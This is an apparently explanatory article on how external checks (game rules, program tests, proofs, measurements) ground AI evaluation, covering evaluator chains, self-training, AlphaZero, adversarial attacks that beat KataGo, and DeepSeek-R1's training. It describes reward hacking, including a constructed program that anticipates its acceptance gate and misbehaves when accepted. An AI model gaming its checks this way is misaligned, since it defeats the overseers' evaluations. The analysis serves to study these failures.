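# External checks on AI evaluation: what games, code, proofs and experiments can verify, and what still rests on human judgment

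## Chains of evaluators and what an external check adds

In machine learning, an evaluator is anything that judges the output of an AI system, such as a person who reads an answer, a second model that scores it, or a set of program tests. Developers use evaluators during training to steer a system towards some outputs and away from others, and afterwards to find out how good the system is and what they can safely do with it. Most of these judgments start from human opinion, but an external check bases its verdict on rules, a computation, a measurement or a recorded fact, rather than on anyone's opinion of the answer. For example, the rules of chess determine whether a game has ended in checkmate, running a program shows whether it crashes on a given input, and a microscope shows whether a cell culture glows.

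Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers have found several ways to evaluate more answers with less of it. The best known is the reward model. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and developers fit a model to predict those choices. The fitted model can score far more answers than people could read, and a language model in training learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually from a prompt containing the question, the answer and perhaps a list of criteria. In recursive evaluation, AI helps people judge AI. A model drafts a critique of a long answer, and a person reads both and makes a judgment, which developers use to train the next critic. That critic then helps people judge harder answers.

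Each of these practices builds one level of evaluation on another. Labellers supply the comparisons for a reward model, the reward model shapes a language model, and that language model judges its successor. An evaluation chain is closed if each evaluator learned from, or was checked by, only the one before it. The first link, usually a group of people, is the base evaluator. The last judge may be fast, inexpensive and perfectly consistent, but its verdicts still depend on what those people could distinguish.

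### How information runs down a chain

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, puts a limit on such chains. Write T for the correct answer to a question, L for the human label, E₁ for an evaluator that learned from the label and E₂ for one that learned from E₁. In the chain T → L → E₁ → E₂, each item depends on those further left only through its immediate neighbour. The mutual information I(T; L) is the average amount by which seeing L reduces uncertainty about T, in bits; one bit settles a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The inequality is then

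I(T; E₂) ≤ I(T; E₁) ≤ I(T; L).

Processing a signal, by any method, deterministic or random, cannot increase the information it carries about its source.

Suppose a labeller answers yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes, and is right 80 percent of the time on both kinds. A source that is right with probability p carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits about each answer, so the labeller carries 0.28 bits. An evaluator then reproduces the label correctly 95 percent of the time, with errors that are independent of everything else. It gives the right answer when it copies a right label (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76) or miscopies a wrong one (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01), so it is right 77 percent of the time. A second evaluator that copies the first equally well is right 74.3 percent of the time. Each copying multiplies the margin over chance by 0.9, so the labeller's margin of 30 points falls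 to 27, then 24.3, and to about 10.5 after ten copyings.

| Source of the verdict | Right answers | Bits about the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | 80% | 0.28 |
| Evaluator that copies the label | 77% | 0.22 |
| Evaluator that copies the first evaluator | 74.3% | 0.18 |
| Tenth evaluator in the same line | 60.5% | 0.03 |
| Test with 5% error | 95% | 0.71 |

The copying evaluator differs from the label one time in twenty, and the test is wrong about the truth equally often. Suppose the labeller has answered yes. If the copying evaluator agrees, the chance that yes is correct remains 80 percent, because its agreement gives no information about the truth beyond what the label already gave. If the test agrees, and its errors are independent of the labeller's, the chance rises to 98.7 percent.

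In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the rate at which the check passes correct answers divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. For the test, that ratio is 95 to 5, or 19, which turns the labeller's odds of 4 to 1 into 76 to 1. The copying evaluator has a ratio of one for anyone who has already seen the label, so its approval leaves their odds unchanged. Aksu also uses the data-processing inequality to show that any number of verifiers working from the same evidence cannot beat the best decision that evidence allows. How far these results apply to a real system depends on whether its checks err independently, which is hard to establish.

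### Pooling, shared bias and other sources

None of this determines how accurate a trained evaluator will be. A real reward model can be more accurate than the people who labelled its data, which is consistent with the theorem.

One way is to pool labels. If three labellers are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. The figure rises to 94.2 percent with five labellers and 98 percent with nine. A reward model does something comparable across many thousands of questions, since random errors on similar questions tend to cancel while the pattern in the labels remains. The inequality still holds if L is replaced by the whole collection of labels, but a large collection can carry a great deal of information.

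Pooling labels does not remove errors that the labellers share. Suppose that one question in ten has a confident wrong answer that misleads most readers, so each labeller gets it right only 35 percent of the time, and that each is right 85 percent of the time on all other questions. Each labeller's average accuracy is still 80 percent. As the panel grows, its majority's accuracy approaches 90 percent but cannot pass it, because adding voters makes the wrong verdict more certain on the misleading questions. Aksu proves the general result that the error rate of a very large panel approaches the probability of a question on which the typical member does worse than chance. The same paper shows that if any two members have a correlation of γ, the vote share of a panel of any size is no steadier than that of 1/γ independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members give a vote share about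 as steady as that of ten independent voters. In the example the correlation is 0.14, so even a very large panel is equivalent to about seven independent voters. An evaluator trained on this panel's labels will learn the shared mistake as it learns any other regularity in the data.

There is some indirect evidence on whether model judges share errors with the models they grade. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) used 26 versions of language models from five pretraining families to predict digit sequences generated by simple programs. They measured the direction in which each model's predictions departed from anything a weighted mix of those programs could produce. These departures correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and at 0.29 between models of different families. They call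 this comparison exploratory because they chose it after an earlier one had shown no family effect, and they warn that the geometry of the fit may force part of the correlation. Predicting digits is also very different from grading essays. Still, the finding is consistent with the idea that a judge tends to miss the errors of models from its own family.

Developers usually build reward models and model judges from language models pretrained on a large body of text, much of which bears directly on the questions being evaluated. Information about the truth therefore also reaches the evaluator through books, measurements and working code, without passing through the labels. An evaluator that combines a label that is right 80 percent of the time with an equally accurate, independent guess has 0.46 bits of information per question instead of 0.28, and when the label and guess agree, they are right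 94 percent of the time. This is one reason to expect some benefit from weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels. The figures in the table assume that the evaluator learns about the truth only from the labels, which is almost never the case for an actual language model. The assumption comes closest to holding on questions where the pretraining text, too, only records what people think.

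Recursive evaluation can also add an external check to a chain of evaluators, but only at certain points. If a critic flags one line of a long calculation and a person redoes that line and finds it wrong, the person's verdict rests on arithmetic, which their unaided judgment did not. If the person takes the critic's word for it, no external check has been added.

### Specification, verdict and reading

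An external check has three steps, and only the second is free of opinion. First, people write a specification of what to check, such as the rules of a game, a set of tests, the statement of a theorem, a laboratory assay or a metric. Second, the environment determines whether the specification is met. Third, people, or models acting for them, treat the result as evidence for something they care about. For example, a programmer who wants a reliable sorting routine writes ten test cases, the computer runs them and all ten pass, and a manager concludes that the routine is ready for customers. But the test cases may leave out empty lists, and the manager may take the ten passes to cover a situation that no test resembled.

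Verdicts can come from computation, measurement or a constructed answer. In a computed check, somebody works out a result that already follows from fixed rules, as in a game, a program run or a proof. In a measured check, somebody observes a result that depends on the state of the world, as in an experiment. A constructed answer is a correct answer that the experimenters know because they built it into the test or withheld it from the system they are testing.

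Zenil and colleagues use information theory to distinguish computing from measuring. A new measurement adds evidence, while a computation derives a consequence of the existing evidence that a learner with limited time had not reached. The computation can therefore be useful even though, by the data-processing inequality, it adds no information about the source of the data. AlphaZero raises the same question of how a system can learn anything new from fixed rules. The inequality does not help in choosing between two methods that work from the same data, because it sets the same limit for both, even though one may find the answer and the other never does.

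A false acceptance occurs when a check passes an answer that does not meet the purpose behind the specification. This can happen even when the check's verdict is correct. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in its study of gates, its term for automatic procedures that accept or reject updates to an AI system, including reward models, test suites and automated reviewers. Suppose a benchmark has twenty tasks, each with a time limit, and a program solves all twenty but always just after the limit, so it scores zero. The first update makes the program solve one task immediately but get another wrong, leaving eighteen slow and correct. The score rises to one, and the number of tasks the program can solve falls to nineteen. Each later update makes the same trade. After ten accepted updates, the score has risen from zero to ten, and the program solves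 only ten of the twenty tasks.

Every verdict in that run is accurate, and no program in it cheats. The time limit made the score a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a property that people cannot measure directly, and the loss occurred after the limit. Moser and colleagues propose keeping the ordinary time limit for speed and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one, which would expose the loss once the longer limit exceeded the delay. Someone has to think of making that change to the specification.

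Checks become less reliable when the system under evaluation can anticipate them. Reward hacking means scoring well on a check in a way that defeats its purpose, and Moser and colleagues construct an extreme case. Their candidate program contains a copy of the gate that decides whether to accept it. The program runs this copy on itself, then behaves badly if the result is "accept" and well if the result is "reject", so the gate is wrong either way. Therefore, no automatic gate that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. The proof also covers gates that use randomness, provided their error rate stays bounded. This is a worst-case theorem about programs that may run forever. The construction fails under a time limit, because the candidate would have to run the whole gate within the time the gate allows it. A correct gate is then possible again, but the guarantee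 covers only the time-limited score. The theorem also excludes gates that consult a human, since a human is not the kind of procedure the proof covers. Moser and colleagues take this as an argument for grounding decisions outside the loop, although the human may still be wrong.

### Self-training with and without outside evidence

The clearest case of a closed loop is a model that trains on its own output. Zenil and colleagues show that if a successor learns only to imitate its predecessor, under the usual training loss, the ideal successor is an exact copy. This is because the expected loss splits into a part that the successor cannot change and a part that is zero only when the two models' output distributions are the same. With a finite number N of samples per generation, the copy is imperfect, but nothing in the procedure makes the changes improvements. In a simple resampling model, the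 variety of outputs shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N each generation.

Their experiment compares such a loop with two others that receive evidence from outside. The learner had to identify a hidden rule that generates a string of zeros and ones. The experimenters defined 11,250 simple deterministic rules in four families and used 48 of them, twelve from each family, as targets. In every condition, the learner saw the first eight bits of the string and then went through fourteen cycles, adding one bit to its evidence in each.

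In closed self-training, the currently favoured rule supplied the new bit. In the second condition, the experimenters supplied the true bit at a random position. In the third, they supplied it at the position where the learner's leading candidate rules disagreed most. All three loops then had to predict 64 further bits. The closed loop got 53.8 percent right, hardly better than guessing and about where it had started. The loop with random positions reached 99.0 percent, and the loop with selected positions reached 100 percent. The closed loop identified the exact rule for 1 of 48 targets, the random-position loop for 42, and the selected-position loop for all 48. The selected-position loop found the rule in about five cycles on average, compared with a little over seven for the random-position loop.

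In all three conditions, the favoured rule fitted the accepted evidence perfectly at every cycle. Anyone monitoring only internal consistency could not have told the loop that was learning from the one that was not.

This result gives only limited support to the general claim that systems need outside verdicts to improve, because arithmetic explains a good part of it. Eight bits can form 256 patterns, so 11,250 rules leave an average of at least about 44 candidates per pattern, and the closed loop never received anything that could choose among them. Bits predicted by the favoured rule can only eliminate that rule's rivals, whether or not the rule is right. The other two loops received up to fourteen additional true bits. The experiment therefore compares a learner that gets more data with one that gets none, and it did not involve a language model. Calling the source of the true bits a "verifier"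 is still fair here, because a bit has only two possible values, so giving the true one amounts to marking a guess right or wrong. The two would not be equivalent for an essay or a research plan, because a mark of "wrong" leaves nearly everything about the right answer open.

The verifier in the experiment also made no mistakes, and the true rule was always in the set the learner searched. Zenil and colleagues say that the results do not establish a universal theorem about language models, and that tests with imperfect verifiers, misleading starting assumptions and equal computing budgets are still to be run. The experiment does show that a loop can stay completely self-consistent for as long as it runs while performing near chance. It does not estimate how often large systems end up in that state.

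Improvement also does not require a constant share of outside evidence. Zenil and colleagues show this in a simple model where each round mixes some outside data into the system's own distribution, and the remaining error depends on the cumulative amount of outside data. If the outside share is a half in the first round, then a third, a quarter and so on towards zero, the original error disappears in the long run. If the share starts at a quarter and falls faster, to a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the original error remains permanently.

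In practice, language models do improve when trained on their own output, sometimes by a lot. A common explanation is that a model can often recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) express this in equations in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, building on an idea they credit to Song and colleagues. As solver, the model produces one answer to each question. As verifier, it produces several, scores them itself, discards the low scorers and, from the rest, keeps the one it is least uncertain about. Training on the kept answers then brings the solver's performance closer to the verifier's.

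Let U_s and U_v stand for the uncertainty of the solver's and the verifier's answers, lower being better, and let G = U_s − U_v be the gap between them. Sun and colleagues assume that both quantities fall at rates proportional to a driving force E, which grows with the gap:

dU_s/dt = −αE, dU_v/dt = −βE, with E ≈ kG − b and α > β.

Since the solver improves faster than the verifier, the gap narrows, the force weakens and progress slows exponentially. Progress stops when the gap reaches b/k, which need not be zero. The solver's final level can be higher than the verifier's starting level. For example, if the solver learns twice as fast as the verifier and the gap closes completely, the solver ends above the verifier's starting level by the width of the original gap. A wider initial gap therefore leads to a better final result, and a model with no gap can't improve.

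In experiments with small open models, the curves did flatten in this way. Over ten rounds of self-training, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 30.3 to 45.1 percent on MATH (competition problems) and from 73.4 to 88.5 percent on GSM8K (school-level word problems), both measured on the training questions. Nobody gave the model the right answers. Selecting among several attempts brought out what the model had already learned in pretraining, so the gain does not conflict with the data-processing inequality. Sun and colleagues also compared three versions of a one-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training. The version that had only been pretrained had the widest gap and improved fastest, while the fully trained version had little left to gain.

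The evidence for a ceiling is stronger than the evidence for these particular equations. Sun and colleagues describe their model as phenomenological, meaning that they chose its form by analogy with potential energy in physics and did not derive it from how networks learn. An exponential curve with an adjustable end point will fit almost any series that levels off over ten rounds, so the close fits they report are weak evidence about the mechanism. A more serious problem is that they measure capability by the language model's own uncertainty, so a model that becomes surer of a wrong answer counts as improving. In these experiments accuracy did rise as uncertainty fell, which the experimenters could check because MATH and GSM8K come with answer keys. On a task without a key, they could not distinguish rising accuracy from growing confidence in wrong answers.

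Sun and colleagues also tried to raise the ceiling by replacing some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Doing so early, late or evenly throughout training made little difference. Compared with plain self-training, Phi-4-mini gained an average of 1.2 points on MATH and 0.1 on GSM8K, while Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, gained 3.4 points on MATH and lost 0.8 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the small models were already within three points of DeepSeek-V3's own 91.2 percent, so they had little to gain from its answers. On MATH, DeepSeek-V3 was right only 60.5 percent of the time. Its answers came from outside the loop, but they were still another model's output, and nothing in the training procedure checked them against the answer key.

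## AlphaZero: learning chess and Go from the rules alone

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules of each game and a learning algorithm, but no human games or advice about good play. Training relied on a check that a computer could run millions of times without anyone judging the moves, because the rules determine who has won. DeepMind released a preprint in 2017 and published the full results in the journal *Science* in December 2018. Although AlphaZero is old by the standards of the field, it is still a useful case because the rules of these games are short and exact, which makes it easier to see what they contributed and what they left open.

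### The algorithm

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The network takes a position s and outputs a list p of probabilities, one for each possible move, and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates the expected result for the player to move. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

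Before each move, the program runs a series of simulations. Each starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network estimates that position's value, and the search includes the estimate in the running average for every move that led there. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the result under the rules instead of the network's estimate.

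At each step of a simulation, the search chooses the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far through that move, and U is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, the documentation of an open-source program that uses the same method, gives the bonus as

U = C · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_total is the number of visits to the position where the choice arises, and C sets the weight of exploration. Charles University's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021) gives a value of C that starts at 1.25 and rises slightly with the number of visits, and notes that DeepMind reported no experiments supporting this choice.

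Suppose there are only two legal moves. The network gives the first a probability of 0.9, and the search has tried it 97 times with an average value of 0.10. The network gives the second a probability of 0.1, and the search has tried it three times with an average of 0.05. With C at 1.25, the first move scores 0.21 and the second 0.36, so the search tries the second again, although its average is lower. The second move's bonus shrinks with each try, so if its average stays at 0.05, the search returns to the first move after four more tries. A move that the network underrates therefore gets a few tries, and many more if they go well.

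In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. The share of visits that each move received forms a second list of probabilities, π, and the program picked its move at random according to π. The same network played both sides. At the end of the game, the rules gave the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

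l = (z − v)² − π·log p + λ‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the gap between the value estimate and the game's result. If the network gave a position 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the penalty is 1.6², or 2.56, compared with 0.36 after a draw. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the proportions the search arrived at. The third, regularisation, keeps the parameters from growing large. The updated network guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets for the next update.

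Only z comes directly from the rules. The search proportions π depend mostly on the network's own value estimates, so a network that learned from π alone would have almost no outside correction. Early in training, when those estimates are noise, the search can find real results only near the end of a game, and accurate values have to spread from there to earlier positions. Also, z records who won one particular game, which may not be who should have won, since a player can win from a lost position if the opponent fails to exploit it.

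*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists what the researchers supplied besides the basic rules. They matched the network's inputs and outputs to the grid of the board, and they used the typical number of legal moves to set how much random noise would push self-play towards unusual moves. They stopped very long games of chess and shogi and counted them as draws. For Go, they used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which are precise enough for a computer to score. These choices affect how games are judged, though none of them is advice about strategy. In training, for example, a chess position that a player could win only after the length limit counted as drawn.

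### Training scale and results in 2018

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. It used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate games and 16 second-generation chips to train the network. The chess run produced 44 million games. In the final matches, AlphaZero played Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion; Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion; and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier self-taught Go program.

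| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

The 2017 preprint reported a shorter match in which each program had one minute per move and Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. The 2018 matches gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Silver and colleagues added matches against the newest version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of openings, and AlphaZero won those too. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so no comparison could be exactly equal. However, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time. These results do not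 show how today's engines would rank.

### How fixed rules can teach something new

The rules of chess fit on a page, but *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷, and at about 10⁷¹ for shogi. AlphaZero's chess training included 2.9 billion positions, fewer than one in 10³⁷ of the total, yet the network learned to play well in positions it had never encountered.

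It is hard to say where this knowledge came from. A game with three possible results can convey at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits through its result, so the results of 44 million games could have given the network up to about 8.7 megabytes, and the searches added more. But Shannon's theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Given the training program and its random numbers, that observer could have predicted every result, so the games would carry no information for them. Another standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The program that produces AlphaZero's trained network is short, so by this measure too, almost nothing was added.

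Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to the assumption of unlimited computation. They propose two measures for an observer with a limited amount of time. Suppose you want to send some data X in compressed form to a recipient who has only time T to process it. You could send a program P that describes the regularities in the data, followed by whatever the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within the time limit, let P* be the one that makes the expected total length

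|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

as small as possible. Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability that it assigns to the data, and E denotes an average over possible data. Epiplexity is the length of the best program, S_T(X) = |P*|. It measures the structure that the limited observer can learn. Time-bounded entropy is the remainder, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], which measures what still looks random to that observer.

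A long series of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that assigns every sequence the same probability predicts it as well as any other. The string 010101… has little of either. Time-bounded entropy differs from Shannon's measure for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which cryptographers use to stretch a short secret key into a long string that looks random. If the generator stretches a random 128-bit key into a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, because the key determines the output. To an observer who lacks the key and can't try every possible key, it looks like nearly a million bits of noise. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming secure generators exist. A fixed computation can therefore create information for a limited observer, although in this case the observer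 can learn nothing from it.

Finzi and colleagues then used elementary cellular automata to look for computations that create structure a model can learn. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a table of eight bits defines a rule. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They compared three rules, known by their numbers, on datasets of 100 million tokens (the units in which a language model reads data).

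Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the models learned to predict the final row almost at once, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, their predictions kept improving slowly, which gave high epiplexity and moderate time-bounded entropy. The three cases are the same in Shannon's terms, because the first row determines the last under every rule. Running each rule also takes the same amount of computation. The rules differ only in how much a model with limited computing power can learn from the data they produce.

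Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training curve. At each step, they take the model's error on new data and subtract the fully trained model's error on the same data, then add up the differences across all steps. The sum is small if the error never falls or falls immediately, and large if it falls slowly over a long period. They also use a more rigorous method, which typically gives values several times lower but ranks datasets in much the same order.

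On this account, chess resembles rule 54 because its consequences are too complicated to see at a glance but regular enough to learn. This is plausible, but Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero only as an example and don't measure its epiplexity. Their chess experiment uses games between people on Lichess. Models that had to reconstruct the moves from the final board picked up more structure than models that saw the moves first. The theory also guarantees much less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with high epiplexity exist, but the proof shows only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's length, which they call very modest.

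This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits what processing can reveal about the source of a signal. AlphaZero's games against itself contain no information about tomorrow's weather or the habits of human players, so no amount of training on them could reveal either. The network learned consequences of the rules, which by Shannon's measure are already known to anyone who knows the rules. The product of two large prime numbers is a simpler example. It determines the two factors, so telling the factors to someone who knows the product adds no Shannon information, even if finding them would have taken that person centuries.

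### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero rediscovered the common human openings during self-play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal activity, although the network had never seen a human game. It is harder to determine whether the network also contains chess knowledge that people lack and could learn.

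In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts inside the network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines from the same search. They looked for the simplest direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the worse ones at every step.

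This procedure yields many directions, most of them useless, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught, by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checking whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could, and it removed 27.1 percent of the remainder.

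In the first phase of the human study, each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no explanation or label for the concept. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles randomly between the first and third phases.

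| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that same square. The weakness later made it possible to sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage. The sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

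This is modest evidence that the grandmasters learned something. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say the players may simply have become more willing to look for strange moves. They describe no control group that practised on other puzzles. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than it appears.

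In this study, a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The rules didn't directly confirm that this move was best, because nobody can calculate most of these positions to the end. The grandmasters were learning from a very strong player, as AlphaZero's results in matches decided by the rules had shown. That record is a good reason to trust its choices in general, but it doesn't prove that any single move is right.

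### Positions that self-play never tested

A program with a strong record can still make serious errors in positions that ordinary opponents never reach. KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked it when it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones and pass, like any other player. It used KataGo's network to predict replies when planning its moves, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

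The first adversary built a small territory in one corner and left stones scattered through the large area KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed as though it had won, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which KataGo was trained with, the stones stay on the board, and KataGo gets no points for the territory around them. The adversary therefore won. Its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

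Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the outcome. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version. The new adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring and ignore the danger to that group until it was too late to save.

| Adversary's method | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
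|---|---|---|
| Early pass | none | 99.9% |
| Ring, with passing restricted | none | 100% |
| Ring, with passing restricted | 4,096 simulations | 95.7% |
| Ring, passing unrestricted | 10 million simulations | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo, with 4,096 simulations per move, already plays much better than the best human players. More search reduced the weakness but didn't remove it. The ring attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the adversary had never trained on, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. The adversaries lose even to amateurs, but they beat KataGo by exploiting a specific gap in what it learned.

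The likely reason is that the training target z comes from games in which the same network plays both sides. If the network misjudges rings of stones, neither side is likely to attack one, so the ring survives and the result reinforces the mistaken value. Real training visits only a tiny part of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, determined largely by the moves the network tends to choose. It therefore lacks the theoretical guarantee of an idealised form of self-play, which converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

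The rules scored all of these games correctly, including KataGo's training games and its losses to the adversaries. The adversaries exposed the weakness by steering play towards positions that self-play had covered poorly. The learner in Zenil and colleagues' experiment gained the same advantage by requesting evidence where its candidate rules disagreed. However, finding a weakness doesn't guarantee a fix. The restriction on passing stopped one attack but not the other, and versions of KataGo trained specifically against the ring attack remained vulnerable to it.

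### When a language model sets its own problems

The rules of Go define the task as well as the result. Every game starts from the same empty board, and in self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. Language models have no such fixed task, so in self-play a model usually has to invent the problems as well as solve them.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) divides self-play into three roles: a proposer that writes problems, a solver that attempts them and a verifier that marks the attempts. In some systems, one language model fills all three. The paper reviews earlier systems and finds that many improved quickly, then stalled or declined after a few rounds. In one, the proposer drifted towards trivial problems, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. Another, which treated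 the model's own most common answer as correct, peaked early and then got worse. Some systems avoided this by regularly adding problems with known answers to correct the verifier.

The absence of an external check can't fully explain why self-play stalls. Liu and colleagues ran their own experiment on programming problems, where running the code decides whether an answer is right. The problems' estimated epiplexity fluctuated dramatically over successive stages of self-play instead of rising. The solver's ability declined, and the proposer's problems collapsed into a few patterns. The loop would have stalled even if every answer had been marked correctly, because the solver had little left to learn from the problems. A solver learns little from problems that are too easy, which resemble rule 15, or far too hard, which resemble rule 30.

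Whether a problem is too hard also depends on the model learning from it. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found that the estimated epiplexity of the same data rose and then fell as the solver got larger. They think the largest models memorised the data instead of learning its structure.

The evidence is preliminary. Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as small and diagnostic, use the less rigorous way of estimating epiplexity, and caution that few others have validated the measure. They recommend improving the proposer and verifier along with the solver, increasing the model's capacity as training proceeds, and letting it seek out new material from outside. Their experiments don't test whether these changes would prevent a stall. The experiments do suggest that AlphaZero improved steadily partly because it always had an opponent about as strong as itself, which a correct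 scoring rule alone would not have provided.

People still have to decide the purpose of the game, even with a well-chosen opponent and a perfect scoring rule. If DeepMind had counted checkmate as a loss for the player who delivers it, the same algorithm would have learned to get its own king mated, and every game would have been scored correctly under those rules. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the results, reports former world champion Garry Kasparov's satisfaction that the program plays in a dynamic style much like his own. The rules of chess don't reward style, so a dull draw and a brilliant one receive the same score.

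## Program tests as a training signal for language models

In chess and Go, a rule determines who has won. Most requests people make of a language model have no such rule, but some come close. A computer can compare the model's answer to a competition problem with the known answer, or run a program it wrote and check the output. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains models on tasks like these. The model attempts a task several times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Nobody has to grade the reasoning or write a solution for the model to imitate.

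### How DeepSeek-R1 learned from right and wrong answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a well-known early case, in January 2025. Newer models have overtaken it, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training in enough detail to follow each step. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text from web pages and e-books, and used reinforcement learning alone to turn it into a first version, R1-Zero.

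Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer. For programming, a computer ran the model's code on a set of test cases. A correct answer earned a reward, and the model earned another of equal weight for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. The algorithm then scored each answer against the others in its group:

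A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, std is the standard deviation of their rewards and A_i is the advantage of answer i. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also caps how far one update can move these probabilities and penalizes drifting far from a reference copy of the model, which the developers replaced every 400 steps.

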